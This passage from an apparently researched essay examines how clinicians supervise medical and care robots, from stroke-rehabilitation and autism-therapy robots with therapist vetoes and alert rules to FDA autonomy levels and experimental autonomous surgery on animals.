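One nurse would not let a robot give drugs for now, but might allow it under supervision if the technology improved. The nurses were happier to have help calculating doses, which they could check before anything reached the patient. Another nurse would not leave a patient alone with a robot, because it could cause fear and distrust, and a third thought nurses should do everything involving physical contact. The nurses were strictest about children, who in one nurse's words "do not have tolerance for error". They welcomed help with transport,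 paperwork and heavy physical work, provided the robots remained under nurses' control.

These nurses did not treat a doctor's approval as final. One pointed out that they question even doctors' orders, so they could hardly follow an AI's recommendation directly. Physician review alone can miss later changes in the patient's condition. At nine in the morning, a physician may approve a robot's plan to help a patient sit up, but by eleven the patient's blood pressure may have dropped. The nurse at the bedside can see this, and she needs the authority to delay the robot without first finding the physician.

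The study cannot show whether such boundaries make patients safer. The nurses had little experience of AI, were about 28 years old on average, and all worked in one city. More experience might change their minds, though perhaps less than one would expect. In a survey that Osaka describes, people who had used robots at work found them more inconvenient than others did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their views on the intermediary's role or the robots' dangers.

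Physicians' associations say physicians should be in charge, while nurses and nursing researchers say nurses should be. Each group knows its own work best but also has an interest in keeping it.

### When stroke patients want someone there

Patients have no such professional interest, and some asked for less supervision. Dembovski, Amitai and Levy-Tzedek (2022), in *A Socially Assistive Robot for Stroke Patients*, held focus groups in Israel with 11 people who had had a stroke two to 20 years earlier and 12 relatives and friends who cared for stroke patients. They watched a two-minute video of healthy people doing arm exercises with Pepper. Three patients wanted another person present until they had learned to operate the system. Three said someone must be there to mediate and help, at least for the first few sessions, and three carers said the same.

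They asked for a person, not necessarily a physician, and mostly for a limited time. One patient wanted the human first and Pepper afterwards, "not at the same time". A carer liked the idea of leaving patients with the robot for 40 minutes and coming back to see what they had done. Most patients insisted that the robot should add to treatment by a human therapist, not replace it. Six also thought it could not give the physical support they needed, for instance with balance or standing. Those six would still need a helper long after learning to use the robot, unless they did all the exercises sitting down.

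People who had only seen a video may have misjudged how much help they would need. Dembovski and colleagues report that patients who had trained with the system rated their ability to control it at 4.8 out of 5. Koren, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek (2022), in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, interviewed 16 patients during and after a programme of 15 sessions. Nine had trained with the robot Pepper and seven with a computer. In the Pepper group, four preferred a human therapist, three preferred the robot and two had no preference. Only one patient raised safety, and that patient was willing to be left alone with the robot. Another complained of failures in almost every session.

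These patients were also having physiotherapy and occupational therapy at the same rehabilitation centre, so if an exercise hurt, they would soon see someone they could tell. They might not have managed as well at home with no professional contact. Still, their ease with Pepper suggests that a therapist could introduce the robot, stay for the first sessions and then step back, if the patient is steady and understands the instructions.

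### What a physician would add

A rule that a physician must be present at every encounter makes most sense in the operating theatre. The surgeon controls every movement of the da Vinci system, so the physician is the robot's user. With a robot that mills bone by itself, the surgeon decides that the patient needs the operation, checks the plan and must take over if something goes wrong. A nurse or an engineer could press the stop button, but neither could switch to open surgery and finish the operation, as surgeons using the Senhance once had to. The World Medical Association therefore wants hospitals to help clinicians keep their skills, through simulation and written procedures for doing essential tasks without AI.

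A robot that coaches exercise in a clinic needs a physician much less often. Pepper's programme for stroke patients consists of games based on everyday movements, such as reaching for a cup or turning a key in a lock, and a physician who attended every session would mostly be watching the patient practise them. A physician can establish at the start what the stroke has damaged and whether the patient's heart can stand the effort, and should see the patient again if a new weakness or pain appears.

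Having a physician watch every session would take a lot of the physician's time. *A robot goes to rehab* reports 306 sessions on this system, some with Pepper and some with a computer, for 24 patients. At the 45 to 60 minutes per session that Koren and colleagues give, a physician who attended all of them would have spent between 230 and 306 hours, or roughly ten to thirteen hours per patient. One patient in the Israeli focus groups said the robot appealed to him because he was entitled to 12 occupational therapy treatments a year, and Pepper could give him more hours of practice. Most of those extra hours would be lost if a physician had to be present for them.

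Families can buy a robot pet without involving a clinician. *Use of a Humanoid Robot in Supporting Dementia Care* (Liao, Jao and colleagues, 2023) lists prices of about $3,000 for Aibo, a robot dog, and $6,000 for the PARO seal, compared with $22,000 to $35,000 for Pepper. A physician would add almost nothing when someone with dementia spends an afternoon stroking a robot seal. The World Medical Association's principle hardly applies, since the seal does not shape the person's clinical care. An attentive family member can notice an aversion to the seal, as staff did in the Japanese group homes.

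More depends on what the family stops doing once the robot arrives. Liao and colleagues analysed comments from 194 people, nearly all in the United States, who had watched a three-minute video about Pepper in dementia care. About half looked after a relative or friend with dementia, and only 11 were in the health worker group. One carer, whose husband and mother had both had dementia, wrote that the robot might have given some peace of mind about leaving them alone at home briefly. Other respondents worried about how Pepper would respond to emergencies. If a wife goes out because the robot is there and her husband falls, a robot that cannot get help has made things worse. A family doctor or visiting nurse could find out whether a patient is being left alone by asking at an ordinary appointment who is at home during the day.

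The answer also changes if the robot manages treatment. The video showed Pepper reminding people to take their medicine, and one respondent objected that the robot assumed the person had neglected a dose and then shamed them into complying. The person may have skipped the tablet because a doctor told them to stop taking it, so someone who knows the current prescriptions has to set up and update the reminders. A pharmacist or nurse could do this, but a physician who changes a prescription needs to know that a robot is still reminding the patient to follow the old one.

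When a robot delivers a drug such as an antibiotic, a physician or other authorised prescriber has already chosen it, a pharmacist can check it, and a nurse can compare the label with the patient's wristband before giving it. A physician walking beside the robot would add nothing to these checks. The nurse's check matters most because it would catch a delivery to the wrong room. The staff who plan the robot's routes and maintain its sensors are responsible for preventing collisions in the corridor.

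### Dividing the work among professions

Whether a physician is needed therefore depends at least as much on the function as on the robot. The table matches four functions to the people whose training suits them. It describes competence, not legal duties, which vary by country.

| Function | Who has the training | When it takes a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | Physicians; nurses and therapists assess patients within their own fields | At the first diagnosis, and when a new symptom has no clear explanation |
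| Prescribing the robot | Surgeons for operations; physiotherapists and occupational therapists for exercise | When an illness or drug could make the robot dangerous for the patient |
| Mediating | Nurses, therapists and care workers who have practised with the robot | When the patient needs an explanation of a medical procedure |
| Stopping | Anyone close by who has practised with the robot | When stopping leaves a medical task unfinished |

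Prescribing is the most contested of these. The World Medical Association wants the physician to have final responsibility for diagnosis, therapy and the "indication", the judgement that a patient's condition warrants a treatment. Read literally, that would make a physician responsible for every exercise a robot leads. But therapists already make many of these choices, as the physiotherapists did with the Armeo Spring, and a physician who countersigned their settings without knowing the device would add little.

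Some prescriptions need both a physician and a therapist. The ReWalk exoskeleton trial, for example, turned veterans away for low bone density or for failing a skills test. Judging whether a bone is likely to break takes a scan and some medical knowledge, while a therapist who has trained many people in the device is better placed to judge whether someone can learn to walk in it. Either professional should be able to rule the patient out.

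Mediating depends on knowing the patient as well as the machine. Carers in the Israeli focus groups feared that Pepper would miss the small gestures that people use when a stroke has damaged their speech. A speech therapist would read these gestures well, and a long-term spouse might read them better. Four of the carers thought the robot would not suit their partners, because their partners could not follow spoken instructions. A physician who sees the patient for a few minutes every three months could easily miss that. In care homes, recreational therapists may be the natural mediators, as some already run sessions with robot seals.

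Who can stop a robot depends on the state in which it leaves the patient. Almost anyone can stop Pepper, including the patient, who is still sitting at a table afterward. An exoskeleton may leave its wearer standing and unable to sit down, so the companion at home needs strength and training. A lifting robot could leave a patient hanging in the air, so the person beside it needs to know how to lower them by hand. These skills require practice with the particular machine but not a medical degree.

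When staff divide the work, each may assume that someone else is handling a new symptom, a risk that one physician in overall charge would reduce. For example, a patient might tell the care worker who sets up Pepper that she has felt dizzy since Tuesday. The care worker assumes that the therapist knows, the therapist assumes that the physician knows, and the robot starts the next exercise. The World Medical Association sensibly insists on a single responsible person, but that person does not have to make the diagnosis. For each patient, a clinic could name one clinician who hears about every new symptom, can suspend the robot at once, and calls the physician when a symptom needs explaining. For someone who trains with Pepper three times a week, the therapist is the obvious choice.

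## How do therapists supervise a robot during treatment?

A therapist who supervises a patient's robot has to decide how much of each session to run herself. She can choose every word the robot speaks, cue it occasionally, step in only when something goes wrong, or read its records a week later. Reducing the therapist's control has saved less staff time than one might expect, because clinics have mostly kept someone in the room for the whole session.

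### A hidden operator

In the most human-controlled approach, an operator makes all of the robot's choices. The operator watches the patient, picks a phrase or gesture for the robot to perform, then watches the reaction and picks again. Researchers call this "Wizard of Oz" control, after the man behind the curtain, because the patient usually doesn't know that the operator exists. According to the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), it was the typical method in research on robot-assisted therapy.

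The method lets a robot with very simple software appear to hold a conversation, but choosing the robot's next line leaves the operator little attention for the patient, so a session may need a second professional. The workshop's organisers thought the method unsustainable in the long term. They did not want full autonomy either, because no robot's choices would be perfect and in some therapies every action has to suit the patient's state at that moment.

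Hiding the operator is also hard to justify outside research. Patients who confide in the robot are telling a stranger at a keyboard, and they have not agreed to that. If the treatment works, it may be because of the operator's judgement, which a clinic does not get when it buys the robot.

### A physician at the button

*Therapeutic educational robot enhancing social interactions in the management of obesity* (Prosperi, Guidi and colleagues, 2022) describes TERESA, a Pepper robot that helps teach patients at an obesity clinic in Rome about hunger, diet, exercise and stress. Patients meet in groups of eight to ten for eight two-hour sessions, one every two weeks. A principal physician leads the sessions with a psychologist or psychotherapist, while an assistant physician openly supervises the robot from a laptop in the same room.

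Therapists exercise much of their control before the meeting by preparing short interventions, such as a summary, a quiz or a story about one of TERESA's "friends". They can do this because they know the topic and how patients usually react to it. During the meeting, the assistant physician follows the discussion and clicks a button when the moment is right. TERESA then delivers the whole intervention by itself, using speech and pictures on its tablet.

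If the principal physician asks how the last fortnight's exercises went and nobody answers, the assistant can have TERESA describe what it did, which gives the patients something to respond to. Some of TERESA's prepared content is deliberately wrong, so that the physician can correct a bad habit in front of everyone without singling out a patient who has it. The therapists also kept TERESA's material simpler than the physician's so that patients would not confuse the two roles.

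This is literally physician mediation. TERESA joins the discussion only when a physician brings it in, because it cannot detect when it would be interrupting. Judging that takes knowledge of the topic and a sense of how the conversation is going. The co-therapist presumably has both, so the task doesn't seem to require a medical degree. Because patients meet as a group, sixteen hours of meetings take two hours or less of the assistant's time per patient.

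Patients tended to regard TERESA as an intelligent, autonomous helper even though they could see the assistant working at the laptop. The operator can therefore be visible without spoiling this impression, so preserving it is not a good reason to hide them. However, seeing the laptop is not enough to make patients understand who is in control.

The average body mass index of the 16 patients who met TERESA fell by 5.0%, compared with 3.3% for 259 patients who had attended in earlier years without the robot. Binge-eating scores fell by 53% in the TERESA group and 41% in the earlier group. Prosperi and colleagues describe a positive trend but say the TERESA group was too small for statistical significance. The comparison has other weaknesses: patients were not randomly assigned, the TERESA group started out lighter but with worse binge eating, and its meetings apparently had an extra member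 of staff.

### A veto over the robot's next move

DREAM, a European research project on therapy for autistic children, set out to replace the hidden operator with supervised autonomy. Therapists first wrote scripts for games with NAO, a small humanoid robot, in which a child practises imitation, taking turns or following someone's gaze. During a game, cameras and microphones pick up the child's movements, gaze and voice. Software estimates how well the child is doing and whether they are still engaged, then proposes the robot's next action. If the child loses interest, the software pauses the script and looks for a way to regain their attention. The therapist follows this on a screen and can reject a proposed action and pick another before the robot moves.

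The veto is necessary because the software often misidentifies children's emotions. Under realistic conditions, it classified their facial expressions correctly only about 64% of the time, partly because children tend to show several emotions at once. If it mistook a child's frustration for amusement, the robot might continue a game that the child wanted to stop. The therapist can prevent this only if she looks at the screen in time.

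The evidence that such robots help comes from two randomised trials. David and colleagues tested one version of the therapy in a clinic and a simpler one designed for schools and homes (*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*, 2025). The clinic trial had 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years, and the other had 63 with an average age of 5.9, according to HealthDay (*Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism*, 2026).

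In the clinic, children had 12 biweekly sessions with either a robot and a human mediator or a human therapist. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that both groups improved by similar amounts, but that the children with the robot were more engaged, judging by their smiles and eye contact. The second trial lasted only five sessions and again found outcomes equivalent to those of standard treatment. Children in that trial imitated a robot better than they imitated a person.

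Neither trial had an untreated group, so part of the improvement might have come from the children growing older. The trials also can't show what supervision contributed. In the clinic, the mediator was still present, so the robot did not free up an adult and would not shorten a waiting list. The benefit was that the children were more engaged, which may be worth having.

### Stopping the robot at once

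*Designing socially assistive robots for clinical practice* (Oliva, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week online discussion with 13 licensed speech-language pathologists. The therapists liked the idea of a robot that gives prompts or runs repetitive drills on command while the clinician makes the decisions. But they wanted to control the pace of the task and how the robot responded to a child's mood, and some wanted to override it in real time. One, thinking of an upset student, said, "I need to be able to stop the robot right away."

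A therapist who is comforting a crying child cannot also read a list of proposed actions on a laptop, so she needs a spoken command or a button within reach. The robot should stop even in the middle of a sentence, because finishing its cheerful praise could make things worse. These therapists constantly adjust their manner, exaggerating their expressions to hold a child's attention and staying neutral when the child is overwhelmed. They expected some children to be scared of a robot and others to fixate on it.

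Most of the 13 were new to such robots, so their views on what a robot could usefully do may change once they work with one. Their demand for an instant stop is more reliable because it comes from experience with upset children.

### When the robot calls the therapist

A veto and a stop button both depend on the therapist noticing a problem. Engineers in Pavia have tried to make the robot call her instead. Guerra, Soldi and colleagues (2026), in *Preclinical evaluation of a safety-aware multimodal robotic pipeline for human–robot interaction*, describe a system for people who, after a stroke, pay too little attention to one side of the space around them. It uses TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm and a touchscreen on its torso. A session runs as follows:

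1. The therapist selects the patient and the exercises on a control screen.
2. The robot drives to a set position next to the patient. In treatment this would usually be on the neglected side, so that its voice and movements draw attention there.
3. It asks whether the patient is ready to begin. It then explains each exercise and asks again before starting it.
4. It runs the exercise alone. In one exercise it opens or closes its gripper and asks which it has done, and in others the patient identifies images or counts shapes on the screen.
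5. It records the answers and sends the results to the therapist, then moves to the next exercise or closes the session.

Fixed rules determine what happens when a session does not go to plan.

| Event | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| The patient asks what the exercise is for | Answers, then returns to where it was |
| The patient's head turns more than 50 degrees away | Calls the patient's attention back |
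| The patient wants a short break | Pauses, and resumes when the patient agrees |
| The patient refuses once | Reassures the patient and asks again |
| The patient refuses twice in a row | Alerts the therapist and waits |
| The software fails to understand three replies in a row | Alerts the therapist and waits |
| The patient asks for help, feels unwell or says stop | Alerts the therapist and waits |

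Once the robot is waiting for the therapist, it cannot resume by itself. She decides whether to resume, repeat the exercise, skip it or end the session. She also has an emergency stop on her control screen. The robot therefore works under supervised autonomy until a problem requires her to step in.

The rules depend on how well the robot recognizes speech. The designers programmed the software to treat unclear speech as unknown, because guessing wrong could do more harm than not guessing. That is sensible, but a patient with slurred speech might have to say three times that she feels ill before the therapist finds out. The rules also don't cover a patient who turns pale but insists that she is fine.

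In a preclinical evaluation, 16 healthy people, aged 54 on average, each went through the procedure twice, a month apart. All completed both sessions without adverse events. They identified the gripper's position correctly in 40 of 48 attempts in the first session and 43 of 48 in the second. The robot had to call their attention back in 5 of 240 spoken exchanges in the first session and 7 of 240 in the second. They rated its usability at 74 out of 100 the first time and 80 the second, where 68 is the usual threshold for acceptable, and reported little anxiety about it.

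These results show that the system runs, but they are little evidence of how well the handover to the therapist works, because nothing serious enough to interrupt a session happened. Guerra and colleagues plan to test how the system handles such failures with healthy people before they try it with patients. Speech recognition is the most worrying problem. In the question-and-answer part of the sessions, 14% of the transcripts looked garbled or incomplete the first time and 17% the second. The participants were healthy and in a controlled setting, whereas many stroke patients have trouble speaking.

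Therapists also need to use their judgement when interpreting the robot's scores. The software treats a score of 75% or more as a success that could justify a harder exercise, and a score below 25% as a reason to simplify it. On their first attempt, the healthy participants averaged 64% at recognising images and 61% at counting shapes, which the software would count as only partial success. A therapist who followed the thresholds strictly might therefore hold a patient back unnecessarily.

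### How often staff step in

Recordings of stroke patients give a better idea of how much human help a robot-led session needs. In *Feasibility, coverage, and inter-rater reliability of the assessment of therapeutic interaction*, Platz, Pedersen and Bobe (2023) analysed videos of 17 stroke survivors training an arm with E-BRAiN, a system in which a humanoid robot gives the instructions. They used THER-I-ACT, an instrument for counting and timing a therapist's interactions with a patient.

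A human therapist led an introductory session and tailored the training to each patient. The robot then led nine sessions with each patient, and the researchers recorded the first and last of these, 34 sessions in total. A supervising therapist sat in the background for safety and to step in if needed. Nine patients had moderate to severe weakness and needed someone to support the arm, which the robot could not do. A helper with no training as a therapist supported it instead, following the robot's instructions, and was present in 18 of the recorded sessions.

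The table gives one rater's average counts per session, with the total time in brackets. A second rater's figures were very similar.

| Interaction | Robot | Therapist | Helper, when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving instructions | 287.5 (1,519 s) | 8.2 (34 s) | 29.9 (57 s) |
| Neutral feedback on results | 16.6 (147 s) | 0.2 (under 1 s) | 0 |
| Showing interest in the patient | 31.4 (201 s) | 1.7 (14 s) | 8.6 (18 s) |
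| Responding to the patient's cues | 0 | 1.4 (4 s) | 0.5 (1 s) |

Sessions lasted 81 minutes on average, and the therapist interacted with the patient for about a minute of that time. The study tested whether raters could count interactions reliably, so it cannot show whether she could have been elsewhere or watching several robots at once. If one of her eight instructions stopped a patient from straining a shoulder, that alone may have justified her staying for the whole session. The robot never responded to a patient's cues, so people had to.

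The helper did more work than the figures show, because THER-I-ACT has no category for holding up an arm. A robot-led session for a patient with a very weak arm occupied two members of staff, whereas one therapist would normally give the instructions and support the arm. The robot could still save a therapist's time if a helper could manage the session alone. The helpers in this study were staff with administrative or scientific jobs, and a relative could perhaps learn to do the same. The therapist would have to be willing to leave the room, and the study did not try sessions without the therapist present.

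### Settings or hands

Some robots, unlike the humanoids in these projects, move the patient's limbs. Researchers disagree about whether the therapist should choose such a robot's settings and watch, or feel and guide the movement herself. *Neurorehabilitation robotics* (Hasson, Manczurowsky and colleagues, 2023) divides her control into three levels. At the high level, she starts, pauses and stops the training and adjusts the routine, for instance if a movement begins to hurt. At the middle level, she intervenes in single movements, for example by triggering each step of a walking exoskeleton. At the low level, she shapes the force within a step. In one such system, she holds a small handle that follows the patient's leg on a treadmill. When she pushes the handle, a robotic arm pushes the leg in proportion.

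Most rehabilitation robots allow only the first two levels, and Hasson and colleagues think therapists lose too much as a result. A therapist who adjusts settings has to judge by eye whether the patient is tiring or resisting, which she could feel if her hands were on the leg. They also suspect that robots help too predictably. If a robot lifts the foot at every step, the patient may come to rely on the lift and step lower once it is gone. A human never pushes exactly the same way twice, and this "messiness" might help patients learn.

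That last argument is a hypothesis, and its proponents accept that too much variation could do harm. They also cite a 2020 clinical guideline that recommended against current robotic treadmill training after stroke, spinal cord injury and brain injury. The guideline is a good reason to be dissatisfied with existing robots, but it doesn't show that hands-on involvement from a therapist would solve their problems.

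Guiding the robot continuously also has practical drawbacks. Robots were supposed to spare therapists the strain of moving limbs hundreds of times per session. Continuous guidance removes much of that strain, but therapists still have to concentrate, and a brief lapse could make the robot resist a movement it should be helping.

Software can also limit how much a robot helps. *Robotic systems for upper-limb rehabilitation in multiple sclerosis* (Albanese, Bucchieri and colleagues, 2024) reviews robots that give only as much help as the patient needs, to prevent "slacking", in which patients make less effort because the machine does the work. One robot waited two seconds after a reaching movement began before it gave a slight push. Another pulled the hand towards a moving target, adjusted the pull to the patient's accuracy, and began to push the hand away once the patient did well enough.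 Both studies found better control of movement, but the first had one patient and the second had seven.

*Intuitive therapist robot patient physical interaction is worth a thousand words* (Luciani, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Delft that tested what direct contact through a robot adds. Thirty-two healthy young people worked in pairs. The trainee wore a robotic arm exoskeleton, and the trainer, in another part of the laboratory, had to guide the trainee's arm into everyday poses, such as drinking from a cup or answering the phone. In one condition, the trainer wore a virtual-reality headset, took hold of the exoskeleton's virtual elbow or wrist with a handheld device, and felt the forces as the arm moved. In the other, the trainer demonstrated the pose on video. The trainer could talk to the trainee in both conditions.

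Guiding by touch was about 3.9 seconds faster per pose, and the elbow moved more smoothly. But the advantage appeared mainly in pairs who used video first, so practice with the exoskeleton probably explains some of it. Instructions made up a smaller share of what trainers said when they guided by touch, though the number of instructions did not fall significantly. Trainers also felt more competent guiding by touch and reported no more effort.

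Trainees reported less effort with touch, but it is unclear whether that is good in rehabilitation, where the patient's effort is much of the treatment. Luciani and colleagues trust therapists to help only when necessary. This may be right, but the experiment included no therapists or patients. It also compared touch with a video demonstration rather than with settings, so it leaves the main dispute, which is about touch and settings, unresolved.

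A compromise that Hasson and colleagues discuss seems more promising than either extreme. The therapist uses the robot to guide the patient's limb, and the robot then repeats what she did. She would guide the limb herself when the patient is new or has changed, and leave later repetitions to the robot. She would still need to come back regularly, because the help she recorded on Monday may be more than the patient needs by Friday.

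### Therapy at home

Therapists have the least control when patients are treated at home. They choose the exercises and limits in advance, and read the results after the patient has trained without them. The patient or a relative has to monitor the session, as companions did in the ReWalk trial. Relatives can also take part in talking therapies. By 2018, 12 autistic children had played social games at home with an autonomous robot and a caregiver for 30 minutes a day over a month. The robot adjusted the difficulty, and the children's attention skills improved.

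A weekly review can catch a patient who has stopped training or is getting steadily worse. It is too slow for pain or dizziness, since a problem on the day after a review could go unread for six days. The therapist also sees only what the robot recorded. In the Pavia experiment, the software sometimes split "chiusa", the Italian for "closed", into "chi usa". A correct answer that the robot misheard can look like the patient's mistake in the log. If the robot moves the patient's arm, the log may also list many completed movements for which the motor did most of the work. The log should therefore keep recordings of doubtful answers and show how much force the patient contributed.

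Remote guidance by touch might one day let a therapist do more than read logs. The Delft trainers were out of reach of their trainees, but both were in the same laboratory, where an experimenter supervised and a switch cut the power when released. The researchers did not measure the delay between the two devices, which could be longer and less predictable over a home internet connection.

The Pavia robot's rules would also need changing for home use. In a clinic, the patient waits only briefly when the robot stops for the therapist's decision. At home in the evening, there may be no therapist to decide, and a patient who has just said she feels ill would be left waiting. The alert has to go to someone who is on duty at that hour, and if no one is, the robot should end the exercise and call a relative or the emergency services.

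## How closely are robots that perform medical procedures supervised?

Someone who can take over from the robot is usually in the room during an operation, unlike during an exercise session at home. Most surgical robots also do very little without that person. To measure how much these robots do on their own, Lee and colleagues searched for every surgical robot that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023.

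One researcher screened 37,981 records from three device databases by hand. This led to 6,445 full reports and, from those, 49 distinct robots. Fifteen of these were older models that gained new capabilities during the period. The team then graded each robot's autonomy.

| Level | Robots | The surgeon's part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 (86%) | Controls the robot continuously | da Vinci, for many kinds of keyhole surgery |
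| 2 | 4 (8%) | Sets up a task, which the robot carries out | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3 | 3 (6%) | Approves a plan that the software has drawn up | TSolution One, which mills bone |
| 4 and 5 | None | | |

The other two level 3 robots guide needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants.

Because the review counts robot models rather than operations, it probably understates how much of robotic surgery is under a surgeon's continuous control. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with the da Vinci system in 2025 (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). However, the FDA summaries for three of the 49 robots did not mention machine-learning features that the manufacturers advertised, so some robots may do more by themselves than the public record suggests.

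Only 19 of the 49 robots had data from clinical testing. All three level 3 robots did, compared with 13 of the 42 at level 1. Lee and colleagues observe that the main safeguard for the more autonomous robots is also the surgeon, who must review and choose what the robot will do. They doubt that this safeguard will be enough for robots more autonomous than today's.

### What has reached the market since

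Two later systems suggest that autonomy is growing slowly and in small tasks. In July 2026 the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava for general operations such as removing an appendix, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson's robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). The surgeon works from a console while other clinicians assist at the table, much as with the da Vinci.

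Moon Surgical's Maestro robot moves only the camera by itself. Its software recognises the surgeon's instruments on the video and keeps a chosen one in the centre, according to *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation by an FDA official (Agler, 2026). If the camera drifts to the wrong place, the surgeon will see that at once and can stop cutting. A robot that moved the blade by itself would give the surgeon much less time to react.

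The FDA has now authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. That total isn't broken down by level of autonomy, and the agency may count differently from Lee and colleagues, so the figure can't show whether the share of autonomous robots has risen. The agency is still working out how to judge these robots. In its notice for a December 2026 workshop, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), it invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to describe their experience, to help it weigh benefits and risks.

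### Machines that carry out an approved plan

Some machines already cut or destroy tissue under a clinician's supervision but with no hand guiding them. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, give three examples. In laser surgery to correct eyesight, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. The lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence. In bone milling, the surgeon checks the plan and matches it to the position of the patient's bone, and the robot then carves the cavity for the implant. In radiosurgery, a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target inside the skull.

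Gumbs and colleagues put laser eye surgery and bone milling at level 4, while Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling TSolution One at level 3. They agree about what the machine does but use different criteria. Gumbs and colleagues give most weight to whose "hand" alters the tissue, which in these procedures is the machine's. Lee and colleagues also consider who works out the strategy and who accepts it. The TSolution One gets level 3 because its software designs a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon must then accept. The AquaBeam also removes tissue by itself, following a treatment map, but gets only level 2.

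The lower grades seem more accurate because, on the scale that Yang and colleagues proposed, a level 4 robot makes medical decisions, and a laser that follows a fixed sequence makes none. But Gumbs and colleagues have a point, because a robot that mills bone in the wrong place harms the patient regardless of who designed the plan.

Most of the physician's work in these procedures, including registration, happens before the machine starts. A registration error is especially dangerous because the robot will carry out a good plan accurately but in the wrong place. While the TSolution One mills, the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. The surgeon can notice if the tool wanders or the leg shifts, but a two-millimetre registration error may look normal on the screen.

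Watching also helps only if the supervisor has time to react. Agler warns that a machine may complete a mistaken action before the user can interrupt it. Stopping a bone mill halfway spares the bone it has not yet reached. A laser that finishes in seconds leaves much less time to intervene, so safety depends more on checks before the start and automatic cut-offs.

Gumbs and colleagues describe pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as level 5 "in all but name". For years, these devices detect and correct dangerous heart rhythms with no clinician involved at the time. They are hardly robots, since they do not move anything, but they are a good counterexample to the idea that a physician must be present whenever a machine acts on the body. A person whose heart has stopped pumping properly cannot wait for a clinician to approve a shock. Still, a physician chose the patient, implanted the device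 and programmed it, and clinicians go on checking it. It is acceptable for the device to deliver a shock without a clinician present partly because its task is so narrow.

### What experimental robots have done

Laboratory robots are well ahead of those used in hospitals, and reports about them often leave unclear who was in control. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) dates autonomous surgery to 1991 and PROBOT, a robot for removing prostate tissue. Soft tissue has been much more difficult to operate on autonomously than bone because it stretches and moves as the robot cuts. The first autonomous removal of a whole tumour, in 2016, used a rubber tumour in a silicone pad, and only two later studies have achieved complete removal.

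The best-known recent experiment used pig gallbladders. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci research robot to clip and cut the tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body. One program generates a verbal instruction from the video, such as to move the left gripper closer, and another converts it into movements. The researchers also recorded demonstrations that began with a mistake, such as a missed grasp, to teach the software to recover.

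The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders without anyone intervening in its movements, though people still did the work of a surgical nurse. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the robot paused during the 17 steps so they could load clips and swap tools, and it was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

Eight successes are encouraging but leave a lot of uncertainty. A robot that fails on 30% of gallbladders would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding on eight in a row. The organs were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. The researchers don't assume their software will always be right, and they argue on the *SRT-H* project page that people should be able to step in easily, for example with a spoken correction.

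In July 2026, researchers in San Diego reported using a humanoid robot to remove two gallbladders from live pigs (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*). A senior surgeon controlled the robot's instruments from a console throughout, so it was no more autonomous than a da Vinci. Other surgeons made the openings and placed the ports, and an assistant at the bedside handled most of the camera work and held tissue out of the way. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) reports that two humanoids completed the second operation, but according to the paper, a second humanoid helped only briefly, and in the first operation.

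Kim and colleagues had automated clipping the duct, among other steps, on dead tissue. In the live pigs, the surgeons clipped the duct by hand because no clip applier fitted the humanoid.

The team had to reposition or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. The second pig had some bile leakage and bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled. In bench tests, the robot followed the operator's hand with a delay of about 156 milliseconds, slightly more than the 150 researchers generally consider desirable, and strayed by around 10 mm when tracing an 80 mm circle. The surgeon had to compensate for such faults, so if anything these operations needed more human skill at the controls than an ordinary robotic operation.

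Liang and colleagues also decided in advance to switch to conventional surgery if the animal's circulation became unstable, if they could not see or reach well enough to continue safely, or if the robot's limitations kept them from finishing safely. They never had to switch, but setting these criteria beforehand meant the surgeon would not have to come up with them while dealing with a problem.

In a September 2026 paper, Yee and colleagues describe a system that comes closer to autonomous surgery on a living animal. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, and trained software to remove the appendix with two robotic arms. The system completed the operation in three of four other rabbits.

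The software chose the movements, but the surgeon told it by keypress which stage it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. The researchers had wanted the software to recognise the stages from video, but this failed with the endoscope they used in the live operations. The robot also could not switch on the electric cutting current by itself. The software had to request the current twice in a row with enough confidence, the instrument's jaws had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and an operator's interlock had to permit it. Yee and colleagues call this arrangement shared autonomy and do not claim full autonomy.

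| Experiment | Subject | Autonomous? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body | Yes, for clipping and cutting | Loaded clips and changed tools |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | Two live pigs | No | Controlled the robot, assisted at the bedside, clipped by hand |
| Yee and colleagues, 2026 | Four live rabbits | Partly | Chose each stage and guarded the cutting current |

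Humanoid robots have also started as assistants. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) had one hold the endoscope while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinus. A person controlled the robot remotely, and the researchers say this operator met the cognitive demands "for now".

### Sedasys and the anaesthetist down the hall

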